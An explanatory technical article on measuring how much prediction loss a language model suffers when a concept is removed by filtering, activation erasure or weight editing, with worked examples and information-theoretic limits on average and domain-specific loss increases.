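# Average and domain-specific prediction loss when a concept is removed from a language model

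## Prediction loss and what it means to remove a concept

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train and compare these models by their prediction loss, which is the average number of bits a model needs to encode the piece that actually comes next in a large corpus, such as a sample of the web. People sometimes want to remove something a model has learned. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, give safety and compliance as reasons to erase specific knowledge. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on editing a model's internal states, adds fairness, such as preventing a classifier from using a person's gender or race. Anyone who does this will want to know how much ability the model lost, and the average loss is the most readily available measure.

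The measured damage from removing a concept depends on which text the loss is averaged over. Suppose a model loses a concept that matters for one token in every thousand, and its prediction loss on those tokens rises by 1 bit per token. On those tokens, the model now typically gives the correct continuation half the probability it gave before. Averaged over the whole corpus, the loss rises by only 0.001 bits per token, which corresponds to a drop in probability of less than a tenth of one percent. Someone assessing the damage could defend using either figure.

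### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. One model trained in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) puts the average token at four to five characters of English.

The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a text has reached the words "After the operation, the" and the model gives "patient" a probability of 1/2. If "patient" comes next, the loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. A token with probability 1/8 would have a loss of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 about 10. The average loss per token over a text is the cross-entropy loss. A compression program built on the model's probabilities would need about that many bits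 per token to store the text.

Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a fair choice among eight tokens. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for how well models fit different kinds of text, uses natural logarithms and powers of e, which give the same perplexity. The loss itself does depend on the base, and dividing a loss in natural units ("nats") by 0.693 converts it to bits. Each extra bit of loss doubles perplexity. For a model that starts at 3 bits everywhere, the removal described above would raise perplexity from 8 to 16 inside the domain and from 8 to about 8.006 over the corpus.

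Loss per token is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, because longer tokens carry more information. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the original text, where a plain English letter takes one byte. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 3 bits per token is 0.75 bits per byte. This is close to the 0.62 to 0.69 bits per byte that *LEACE* reports for three unmodified LLaMA models, released by Meta in 2023, on text like their training data.

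No model can bring its loss down to zero on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, describe this intrinsic entropy as a limit on how accurate any language model can become. A model's expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Nobody knows exactly what the entropy is. Scheibner and colleagues gave four models longer and longer stretches of web text and found that the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, so the measured loss is only an upper bound on the entropy.

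Not knowing the floor does little harm when measuring a removal, because the floor is a property of the text and cancels when one subtracts the loss before the removal from the loss after it on the same passages. This difference is the loss increase. Comparing raw losses between two domains is a much poorer guide, because they can differ even when nothing has been removed. Scheibner and colleagues' unmodified models, for example, had a higher loss per character on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia.

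### Concepts and the text where they help

A concept is a variable, such as whether a passage is about medicine, that a predictor can infer from the context and that changes which next tokens are likely. A model can learn such a variable without labels. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the standard design for language models, only to predict the next word in artificial documents that mixed five topics in varying proportions. In the easiest setting, a linear classifier could then identify a document's main topic from the network's internal state 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a statistical topic model of the same kind that had generated the documents. The researchers also recovered topic information from models trained on natural text, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

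"This speaker is lying" is a less obvious example, but it works in the same way if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had labelled each event mention. About 2% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an honest denial counts as false. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) instead applies classifiers to a model's internal states to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be truthful. Neither paper separates lying from honest error, but that may not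 matter much for prediction, provided that one false statement makes another more likely.

A concept's contribution to prediction is easiest to see when the concept is removed. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) writes the probability of the next token as a sum over concepts of the token's probability under each concept times the concept's probability given the context. In the earlier example, "After the operation, the", suppose that a quarter of the passages containing these words are medical, that the rest are about other topics such as wars and companies, and that each passage's preceding paragraphs make its topic clear. In a medical passage, a model that uses those paragraphs gives "patient" a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit when "patient" comes next. A model that cannot use the topic has to average over all the passages. If "patient" almost never follows these words in the other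 passages, the average is about 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the loss is about 3 bits.

Loss also rises on the military histories, but by less. The blend multiplies the probability of a word such as "army" by 3/4, which adds 0.4 bits. If the two sets of likely words hardly overlap, predicting without the topic at this point raises the average loss by 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.4, or about 0.8 bits. Loss can still fall on individual tokens. In an army surgeon's memoir the next word might well be "army", and a model predicting from the medical topic alone would have given it a lower probability than the blend does. The overall loss increase averages over tokens where loss rises and tokens where it falls.

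The domain of a concept is the part of a corpus in which the concept helps prediction, and the domain share, p, is the fraction of all tokens in that part. A domain doesn't exactly match a subject heading. Many tokens in a medical article are just as easy to predict without knowing the topic, such as the second half of a long word, and a concept about medicine also helps predict the military histories in the example. In practice, researchers tend to take domains from labels that come with the data. Magnusson and colleagues divided their benchmark into 546 domains using labels such as the name of a discussion forum or a programming language.

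Labels like these introduce differences that have nothing to do with knowledge. In Magnusson and colleagues' study, the same model had a perplexity of 391,171 (18.6 bits per token) on arXiv papers from one collection and 14 (3.8 bits per token) on an overlapping set of academic papers from another. They use this case to warn that domains can differ in how their files were processed; the arXiv collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers. Text that involves lying usually has no label. It is scattered through court transcripts, novels and forum arguments, and in each of them the domain begins only once the context has shown that the speaker is lying.

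### Three ways to remove a concept

Removal is any change that stops a model from using a concept. Suppression is deliberate removal of a concept because it, or some inference drawn with it, is unwanted. The three main methods remove slightly different things.

A developer can leave text about the concept out of training. This removes a good deal besides the concept. A model that has seen no medical writing doesn't know the names of drugs and can't recognize that a passage is medical. Filtering may also remove too little. The essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that a filter is unlikely to both catch enough text to keep a large model from guessing the forbidden facts and preserve performance on adjacent tasks. General biology, for instance, is adjacent to medicine because the model should still do well on it, but it shares knowledge with the filtered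 text. The essay adds that the filter has to work the first time, since trials on small models are an imperfect guide to a large one.

Another method edits activations, the vectors of numbers that a trained network computes as it processes a text. The procedure in *LEACE* uses examples labelled with the concept to find the directions in which the activations vary together with the label, then projects those directions out while changing the vectors as little as possible. Afterwards every class has the same average vector, and the paper proves that no linear classifier can then predict the label better than a constant guess. Applying the procedure to each layer in turn, from first to last, is called "concept scrubbing". The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly could survive.

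Finally, a developer can delete or overwrite the parameters (the numbers set by training) that hold the concept. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) make small targeted updates that lower the probability of text about the concept, using the model itself as the classifier that recognises such text. Suslik and colleagues edit the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each vocabulary entry at the input, because knowledge that other methods were meant to erase often comes back under adversarial prompting or a little retraining. This makes changes in loss harder to interpret. If loss barely changes after an edit, the concept may have contributed little to prediction, or the edit may have left most of it in place.

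### The argument that suppression must raise loss

Training pushes a language model toward whatever lowers its prediction loss. If a variable inferred from the context makes the next token more predictable, a model that can infer it can reach a lower loss than one that can't. A developer who suppresses that inference must therefore accept worse prediction. The essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* illustrates why inference helps by comparing a human writer with GPT-4. The writer can put down any word, but GPT-4 has to assign as much probability as possible to the word the writer will choose, and to do that well it must infer who is writing and what they are thinking.

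*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, estimates how much one such inference affects loss. Its example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random makes an error no human reader would miss, but its loss is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always gets the pronoun right. Guessing between the two pronouns adds 1 bit of loss, which is averaged over the sentence's 73 characters.

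*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a related information-theoretic bound for internal states. It calls an erasure perfect when the edited representation carries no information about the concept. The edited representation can then retain at most the information that the original held beyond the concept. This bound does not convert directly into bits of prediction loss, because a representation also contains a lot of information that is irrelevant to the next token.

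For an ideal predictor, the argument can be proved, with some exceptions, but the proof gives only the sign of the change in loss. The size depends on how much information the concept adds to the rest of the context. A medical passage is full of medical words, so a model that cannot represent "this is about medicine" may still get most of the benefit from the words themselves.

Removing a concept can raise loss much more on some sequences than on others, as the truth example shows. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse short sequences that contain two factual statements, either both correct or both filled in at random. When there are many possible answers, ignoring whether the first statement was correct raises a predictor's average loss on the second answer by H₂(ρ) bits. Here ρ is the share of correct sequences and H₂ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of a yes-or-no variable. The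 increase peaks at 1 bit when half the sequences are correct. It is 0.08 bits when 99% are correct, the share used in most of their reported runs. Their probabilities imply an increase of about 0.014 bits on each correct sequence and 6.6 bits on each false one. The argument that suppression raises loss would hold equally well if the increase were 0.08 bits on every sequence.

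## Why a rare concept adds little to the average loss

The average loss counts every token in a corpus equally, so damage to a small part of the corpus has little effect on it. The exact relationship comes from adding up the tokens. Take a corpus of N tokens and score it twice, with the original model and again after the removal. Each token then has its own loss increase. The domain holds pN of the tokens. If their loss rises by d bits on average, together they add pN × d bits. The remaining (1 − p)N tokens add (1 − p)N × r bits, where r is the average increase across the rest of the corpus. Dividing the total by N gives:

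average loss increase = p × d + (1 − p) × r

This identity holds for every model and every method of removal, as long as both scores come from the same text and p is a share of tokens (or of bytes, if the loss is in bits per byte). It extends to any number of domains. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper on how the mix of training text affects a model, defines the text a developer cares about by giving each domain a weight. The loss on that text is the weighted sum of the domain losses.

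If the removal changes nothing outside the domain, r is zero and only the first term remains. For that case, the table gives the increase in average loss, in bits per token, and the rise in perplexity over the whole corpus.

| Domain share (p) | Domain loss rises 0.1 bits | Domain loss rises 1 bit | Domain loss rises 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 (0.7%) | 0.1 (7%) | 0.3 (23%) |
| 1% | 0.001 (0.07%) | 0.01 (0.7%) | 0.03 (2.1%) |
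| 0.1% | 0.0001 (0.007%) | 0.001 (0.07%) | 0.003 (0.2%) |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 (0.0007%) | 0.0001 (0.007%) | 0.0003 (0.02%) |

Each extra bit of loss doubles perplexity, so an increase of 0.001 bits multiplies it by 2^0.001, or 1.0007. In the last column, perplexity inside the domain rises eightfold, but when the domain makes up 0.01% of the corpus, perplexity over the whole corpus rises by 0.02%.

Very different kinds of damage can produce the same increase in average loss. An average increase of 0.01 bits could mean that a tenth of the corpus became slightly harder to predict, or that the model now typically gives the right token half its former probability in a hundredth of the corpus.

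Loss on a domain that makes up 0.01% of a corpus is also hard to measure by random sampling. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each domain in their benchmark, as a compromise between saving compute and reducing sampling error. A random sample would need about a billion tokens to include that many from such a domain.

The identity applies to any two models scored on the same text, so an average can hide uneven gains as well as uneven damage. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with different amounts of computing power and compared their losses on exam questions by subject. In one series, a hundredfold increase in computing power lowered the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte on science and engineering questions, and from 3.16 to an estimated 1.61 on humanities questions. With equal weights, the average improvement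 would be 1.22 bits per byte, compared with 0.89 for science and engineering and 1.55 for the humanities.

### The change outside the domain

An ideal predictor that lost one concept and nothing else would have r = 0, because the domain is defined to include all the text where the concept helps. Actual removals affect more than the one concept, so r is generally not 0.

The outside term is positive when a removal damages something besides the concept. An edit aimed at facts about dangerous viruses might also damage the model's knowledge of ordinary cell biology or make it less fluent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against testing one method of safeguarding models, partly because earlier researchers had found that models treated with it produced garbled output and did worse on unrelated tasks.

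The value of r can also be negative. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. The filtered model therefore got roughly 9% more training on the remaining text in that phase, which could lower its loss on that text. They found no harm to unrelated abilities, but they measured those abilities with benchmark questions, which are too coarse to show whether r was slightly above or below zero.

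Removing information can even help a trained model directly, because such a model doesn't always use its information well. An ideal predictor could not gain this way on average. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that shuffling the distant part of the text a model was reading slightly lowered its perplexity.

When a domain is rare, a very small change r in the loss on other text can outweigh a large change in the domain loss, because r has a weight close to 1. Suppose the domain's share of the text, p, is 0.1% and its loss rises by 1 bit, which adds 0.001 bits to the average. If the loss on all other text fell by 0.002 bits, the average would improve even though the model had become much worse in the domain. A small rise in the average is also ambiguous, since it could come from severe damage to one subject or from very slight damage everywhere.

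### How large domains are on the web

Each broad subject makes up a few percent of web text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 topics. They labeled each page with its most prominent topic, using a small classifier that imitates the labels of a much larger language model. The largest topic is entertainment, at 8.1%, and the smallest is adult content, at 1.1%. They deliberately merged rarer subjects into broader ones, so mathematics counts as science and technology.

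*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) provides narrower categories for a larger collection of 24 trillion tokens, also from Common Crawl. Its labels include a subject code like those on library books. Mathematics accounts for about 0.5% of the pages. A stricter selection of mathematical pages that show reasoning and are technically correct has 29 billion tokens, or about 0.12% of the collection. In a separate sample of 102.6 million pages, only 12,835 came from 42 hand-checked mathematics sites.

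The next table applies the identity to some of these shares. The calculation assumes that the loss rises by 1 bit per token in the domain and stays the same elsewhere, and that a domain's share of pages roughly equals its share of tokens.

| Domain | Share | Average loss increase (bits) | Rise in perplexity | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% of tokens | 0.081 | 5.8% | Wettig and colleagues |
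| Health | 6.5% of tokens | 0.065 | 4.6% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Science and technology | 4.1% of tokens | 0.041 | 2.9% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Crime and law | 3.1% of tokens | 0.031 | 2.2% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Scientific medical pages | 1.8% of tokens | 0.018 | 1.3% | Hojel and colleagues |
| Mathematics | 0.5% of pages | 0.005 | 0.35% | Hojel and colleagues |
| Hand-checked mathematics sites | 0.013% of pages | 0.00013 | 0.009% | Hojel and colleagues |

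Dilution is therefore fairly mild for a whole subject like health. A developer would probably notice a 4.6% rise in perplexity. The average becomes uninformative when the removed material is narrower, such as one branch of virology, or when the concept affects only a few words on each page.

### One wrong pronoun

A person's gender is a concept of the latter kind, as in the sentence from *The Scaling Hypothesis* about Janelle, who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". Suppose two models assign the same total probability, q, to "he" and "she" after "because". One has learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name and assigns nearly all of q to "she", so its loss on "she" is close to −log₂ q. The other splits q evenly between the two words, so its loss is −log₂(q/2), which is 1 bit more than −log₂ q for any q.

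Averaged over the whole sentence, the one bit of loss from this glaring mistake comes to about 0.014 bits per character, or about 0.07 bits per token if the sentence has 15 tokens.

A model that had lost the concept of gender would probably predict each pronoun according to how common it is. If "he" were twice as common as "she", the loss would rise by 1.58 bits whenever the right word was "she" and by only 0.58 bits whenever it was "he". *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, cites a similar ratio in the training data of PaLM, a Google model, where 30% of documents contained "he" or "him" and 14% contained female pronouns. Removing the concept would then raise the loss more on text about women than on text about men, and the average over both would hide the difference.

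Other noticeable errors are rarer still. The essay mentions a story in which someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. It estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the average loss, though it also argues that these last fractions of a bit are the most valuable. At that average, an error that adds 1 bit must occur less than once in 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens.

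### Changing the corpus

Adding unrelated text to the corpus shrinks the increase in average loss. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens includes 10,000 medical tokens, and the removal makes each of those 1 bit harder to predict without affecting the rest. The average loss rises by 0.01 bits. If the corpus also included nine million tokens of sports reports that the removal doesn't affect, the average would rise by only 0.001 bits, although the increase on medical tokens would still be 1 bit.

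A similar effect appears when the added text is meaningless. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short, sensible sentence with a perplexity of 17.21. Putting a long run of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity of the whole text to 5.85, which means the average loss fell from 4.1 to 2.5 bits per token. Part of the drop may come from the change in context, since the sentence was no longer at the beginning. The paper attributes the drop to length and reports lower average perplexity on datasets with longer texts.

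Ordinary data cleaning also changes p. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects web pages for their educational value, raises the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and cuts entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. If a removal adds 1 bit per token on science and technology pages and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.041 bits on the unfiltered text and by 0.158 bits, almost four times as much, on the filtered text.

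Evaluators can also set the weights directly. In the benchmark by Magnusson and colleagues, ordinary perplexity weights each domain by the number of tokens they chose to sample from it, and web crawls have a much smaller share than in most training data. They also report a macro average, which weights every domain equally. Because it averages perplexities rather than losses, the domain with the highest perplexity has a very large influence. The arXiv domain, with a perplexity of 391,171, is one of seven in its source, so it adds about 56,000 to that source's average. If they had averaged the losses and then converted that average to a perplexity, arXiv would have multiplied the result by about 6.

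### Changing the domain

Redrawing the domain can greatly change the domain increase, but it doesn't affect the average increase, which is computed over all tokens. In the pronoun example, the domain increase depends heavily on whether the domain is defined by documents, sentences or tokens. Suppose that 14% of documents contain "she", as in the PaLM data, and that every document has 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that removing the concept makes two pronouns in each document with "she" 1 bit harder to predict, and that each of these pronouns is in its own 15-token sentence.

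| What belongs to the domain | Domain share (p) | Domain loss increase (bits per token) | Average loss increase (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents with "she" | 14% | 0.002 | 0.00028 |
| Sentences with an affected pronoun | 0.42% | 0.067 | 0.00028 |
| The affected pronouns only | 0.028% | 1 | 0.00028 |

The concept looks more common, and the damage from removing it less serious, when we count documents instead of tokens. The share of documents also depends on which documents are included. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, reports a share of 28% for "she" pronouns, but only within a subset of the documents. Anyone who reports the effect of a removal as an increase in loss on a domain therefore has to describe the domain too.

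Subject labels leave similar room for choice, since a page about computing may be a programming guide or an advertisement for laptops. Hojel and colleagues found that 7.5% of web pages have computing codes, and 4.8% have both a computing code and a suitable page type, such as documentation or a forum. The smaller set still includes 94.9% of the pages from hand-checked programming sites, compared with 96.5% for the larger one.

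O'Brien and colleagues faced the same choice when deciding which biology documents to filter out of the final phase of training. A keyword list flagged 9.36% of the documents, and a classifier trained on expert labels narrowed these to 4.96% of all documents. If a removal raises the loss by 1 bit per token on the smaller set and has no effect on the documents the classifier cleared, the average increase over the larger set is only about 0.53 bits per token.

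Measuring loss on particular tokens can reveal an effect that barely changes the average. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, shuffling or replacing text more than 2,000 tokens back had minimal effect on overall perplexity. But when a word had appeared earlier only in that distant text, deleting those appearances made the model worse at predicting it.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast across seven model designs that differ in how their layers draw on earlier text. In some designs, certain layers can use only the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. At 480 million parameters, the fitted curves for average loss on web text nearly coincide for all seven. A second measure concentrates on tokens whose prediction requires distant context. By that measure, the designs differ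 widely early in training, with the 2,048-token window doing especially badly, and the gaps shrink as training continues. The second measure also used government reports instead of web pages, so the contrast is not due only to which tokens are counted.

Common words make the effect of removing a rare concept hard to see in the average loss. Magnusson and colleagues totaled one model's loss for each entry in its vocabulary and found that 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of the overall loss. Frequent entries are easier to predict on average, but they occur so often that they dominate the total. The name of a rare drug may have a high loss every time it appears and still add almost nothing to that total.

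Narrowing the domain can go too far, however. Some tokens become easier to predict after a removal and others harder, partly by chance. If an evaluator defines the domain as the tokens whose loss rose most, the average increase in the domain will be large even when the removed concept had little to do with those tokens. To avoid this, the evaluator has to define the domain before seeing the results, using a rule such as "every pronoun that refers to a named person".

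## Upper limits on the two losses from information theory

The weighted sum that links domain loss to average loss holds for a domain increase of any size. Information theory limits that size, at least for a predictor that makes the best possible use of the information it has left. If a concept is present in one token in a thousand, losing it can raise such a predictor's average loss by at most about 0.0114 bits per token, and its loss where the concept is present by at most 9.97 bits per token. A rarer concept has a lower limit on the average increase and a higher limit on the increase where it is present.

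### The value of a concept in bits

Let X be the next token, Z the concept, and W everything else in the context that the predictor can use. Given particular values w and z, the next token follows a true distribution P(x | w, z). By Gibbs' inequality, a predictor's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match this distribution, and this minimum loss is the distribution's entropy. Averaged over all contexts, the minimum loss is the conditional entropy H(X | W, Z).

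A predictor without Z does best by blending the distributions for the different values of the concept. It weights each by how likely that value is, given the rest of the context:

P(x | w) = Σ P(z | w) × P(x | w, z), summed over the values z

Its average loss is H(X | W). Subtracting the loss of the predictor that has Z gives the cost of losing the concept, which is the conditional mutual information:

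I(X; Z | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | W, Z)

This quantity is never negative. In the earlier example of "After the operation, the", it was about 0.8 bits.

The derivation is standard. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) study how much side information lowers the best achievable loss, for any kind of loss. They require that this benefit not grow when the target is simplified without losing anything relevant to the side information. If the target has at least three possible values, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. When the predictor already has other information, the measure becomes conditional mutual information. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) also describes mutual information as the decrease in average loss from observing a variable.

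### When losing a concept costs nothing

The conditional mutual information is zero when Z makes no difference to the next token once W is known. Sometimes the concept is irrelevant at that point. After "appendec", the next token is almost certainly "tomy", whether or not the passage is medical. In other cases the concept matters, but W already determines it.

Suppressing a concept is therefore guaranteed to raise loss only if the concept carries information about the next token that the model cannot get from anything else it still has. This condition fails for an ideal predictor that reads the whole text, because its estimate of the concept, such as whether a passage is medical or a speaker is lying, comes only from that text. Deleting the estimate but keeping the text does not raise its loss, because the predictor can compute the estimate again. A removal raises the loss of the best remaining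 predictor only if it also limits what that predictor can extract from the text. W in the formula then stands for whatever the predictor can still extract.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of such redundancy, using a hypothetical model whose internal state has one direction for the choice of verb and another for whether the verb is singular or plural. In the invented data, 30% of the verbs are "walk", always plural, and 70% are "goes", always singular. Erasing the direction for number leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number in place, because number can still be inferred from the choice of verb. A predictor refitted to the remaining direction would perform just as well. Removing the 0.88 bits would require erasing the choice of verb too, which would remove all the model's information about the next word.

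Redundancy in real models is less extreme. Guerner and colleagues used the erasure method from *LEACE* to find and remove a direction for verb number in two models. They estimated that about 31% of the original information about number remained in GPT-2 Large and 25% in Llama 2. They could not tell whether correlated features or a nonlinear encoding of number explained the remainder.

Context can also make a concept more useful for prediction than it would be alone. Suppose a speaker answers yes-or-no questions and lies half the time, and the true answer is "yes" half the time. By itself, knowing whether the speaker is lying doesn't help predict whether the next word is "yes" or "no". If earlier text has established the true answer, knowing whether the speaker is lying determines the next word, providing one bit of information. Removing a concept may therefore increase the loss substantially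 even if the concept seems useless when measured alone.

### Two limits for a yes-or-no concept

For a concept that is either present or absent, such as whether a passage is medical, let p be the share of tokens where it is present. Removing the concept can also make text where it is absent slightly harder to predict, so the share of text where the concept helps can be larger than p.

The limit on the average follows from the symmetry of mutual information. The concept carries as much information about the next token as the next token carries about the concept, and this cannot exceed the uncertainty about the concept. Further context can only reduce that uncertainty on average, so:

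I(X; Z | W) ≤ H(Z | W) ≤ H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This bound is also standard. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues, 2018) uses it as the starting point for sharper results.

The limit where the concept is present comes from looking at the blend itself. Let P₁ be the distribution of the next token when the concept is present and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. If the rest of the context gives no hint either way, the best substitute is pP₁ + (1 − p)P₀. This blend gives every token at least p times the probability that P₁ gives it. Taking minus the logarithm turns the factor p into an added term:

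loss under the blend ≤ loss under P₁ + log₂(1/p)

The inequality holds for each token separately and is the usual bound for a blend of predictors. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives it in the same way for whole sequences. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Nielsen, 2019) studies the corresponding divergence, from a distribution to a blend that contains it. It proves a bound of log(1/(p(1 − p))) for any two blends of the same distributions. At p = 0.001, this bound is looser by only 0.0014 bits.

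By the same reasoning, the loss rises by at most log₂(1/(1 − p)) where the concept is absent. The table gives all three limits in bits per token.

| Share of tokens with the concept (p) | Limit on the average increase | Limit where the concept is present | Limit where it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 3.32 | 0.152 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.64 | 0.0145 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 9.97 | 0.0014 |
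| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.29 | 0.00014 |

As the concept's share of tokens falls from 10% to 0.01%, the upper limit on the average loss increase falls by a factor of more than 300, while the limit where the concept is present rises fourfold. Both changes occur because a predictor without information about which distribution applies has to divide its probability according to how common each one is, so a rare concept gets very little. At a share of 0.1%, the probability of the right token in text with the concept can fall to a thousandth of its former value. Loss on all the other text rises very little, and about 87% of the maximum average increase comes from the one token in a thousand where the concept is present.

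The truth example from Ravfogel and colleagues nearly reaches all three limits in the 1% row when 1% of the sequences are false and there are many possible answers.

In real text, the rest of the context usually gives some hint, so the weight on P₁ varies from place to place. For a medical remark in the middle of a football report, the limit is 16.6 bits instead of 9.97 if only one such context in 100,000 is medical. But Bayes' rule implies that the average limit over all tokens where the concept is present is at most log₂(1/p). The average is lower than log₂(1/p) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the contexts found with the concept and contexts in general, so the possible damage is smaller when the surrounding text is more distinctive.

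The token-by-token inequality holds even if P₁ and P₀ are inaccurate. Suppose a developer ran a model once as if every passage were medical and once as if none were, then blended the two outputs with weights of 0.001 and 0.999. On a medical token, the blend's loss would exceed the medical version's by at most 9.97 bits, however good or bad the model was.

### Overlap between the two distributions

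A predictor reaches these limits only if the tokens that are likely with the concept are impossible without it. This is rarely true of ordinary language, because many of the next tokens in both medical and non-medical text are articles, commas and the ends of words.

Total variation distance measures how little two distributions overlap. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Melbourne and colleagues prove that, for two distributions, the average increase is at most this distance times H₂(p). Each distribution can be split into a part that both share and a part that only one has. Confusing the two distributions adds no loss on the shared part, so only the remainder can contribute to the increase. The same split also scales down the limit where the concept is present.

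If the distance were 0.2 in every context, the limits for a concept with a share of 0.1% would fall from 0.0114 to 0.0023 bits on average and from 9.97 to 2.0 bits where the concept is present. An increase of 2.0 bits is still large, since it typically reduces the probability of the correct token to a quarter of what it was.

Single tokens follow the same pattern. Suppose "patient" has a probability of 1/2 under the medical distribution and 1/100 at the same point under the distribution for ordinary text. If the blend gives the medical distribution a weight of 0.001, the probability of "patient" is about 0.0105. The loss rises from 1 bit to 6.6, an increase of 5.6 bits. This is below the upper limit of 9.97 bits because nearly all of the blend's probability for "patient" comes from the ordinary-text distribution.

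### Concepts with several values

Some concepts, such as the specialty a medical article belongs to, have many values but matter only inside one domain. Suppose the predictor can still recognise medical text but can no longer tell k specialties apart. Its uncertainty about the specialty is at most log₂ k bits, so the loss rises by at most log₂ k bits per token in the domain. The specialty doesn't affect predictions outside the domain, so the average increase over the whole corpus is at most p log₂ k bits per token, where p is the domain's share of tokens. With eight specialties and a domain share of 0.1%, the limits are 3 bits per token in the domain and 0.003 bits per token over the whole corpus.

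The loss can reach log₂ k bits only if the concept's k values are equally common. Otherwise the limit is the entropy of the values, and the loss is larger on the rare ones. For the choice between "he" and "she", k = 2 and the limit is 1 bit per pronoun. If "he" is twice as common as "she", the limit on the average loss from removing the concept of gender falls to 0.92 bits per pronoun.

If the predictor can also no longer tell medical text from other text, the two kinds of uncertainty add. The limit in the domain becomes log₂(1/p) + log₂ k, or about 13 bits in the example with eight specialties. The limit on the average becomes H₂(p) + p log₂ k, or about 0.0144 bits.

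### Not told and not allowed to infer

A language model that isn't told a document is medical can usually infer this within a sentence or two. The limit of 9.97 bits therefore has very different consequences for a predictor that isn't told the topic but can infer it than for one that must act as if it did not know the topic.

Suppose one document in a thousand is entirely medical. A predictor can blend two distributions over whole documents, with a weight of 0.001 on the medical one. The blend gives each medical document at least a thousandth of the probability that the medical distribution gives it. A document's total loss is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the inequality for single tokens also applies to whole documents. The blend's loss on a medical document is therefore at most 9.97 bits higher than the medical distribution's, however long the document is. For a document of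 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.01 bits per token. Averaged over medical and other documents of this length, the limit is H₂(p)/1,000, or about 0.00001 bits per token.

The bound on the total is standard, and dividing it by document length is simple arithmetic. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the same bound for a predictor that blends any countable list of sources. The predictor's additional loss relative to each source is at most minus the logarithm of that source's weight. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, shows that the blend's predictions converge to those of the true source if the blend includes that source.

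Most of the extra loss occurs at the beginning of a document. Suppose that every token of a medical document is twice as likely under the medical distribution as under the ordinary one. Each token then doubles the odds that the document is medical, so the odds rise from 1 to 999 at the start to about even after ten tokens. The extra loss is almost 1 bit on the first token, 0.41 bits on the eleventh and less than 0.001 bits on the twenty-first. The first ten tokens account for 9.0 bits of the total of 9.97 bits.

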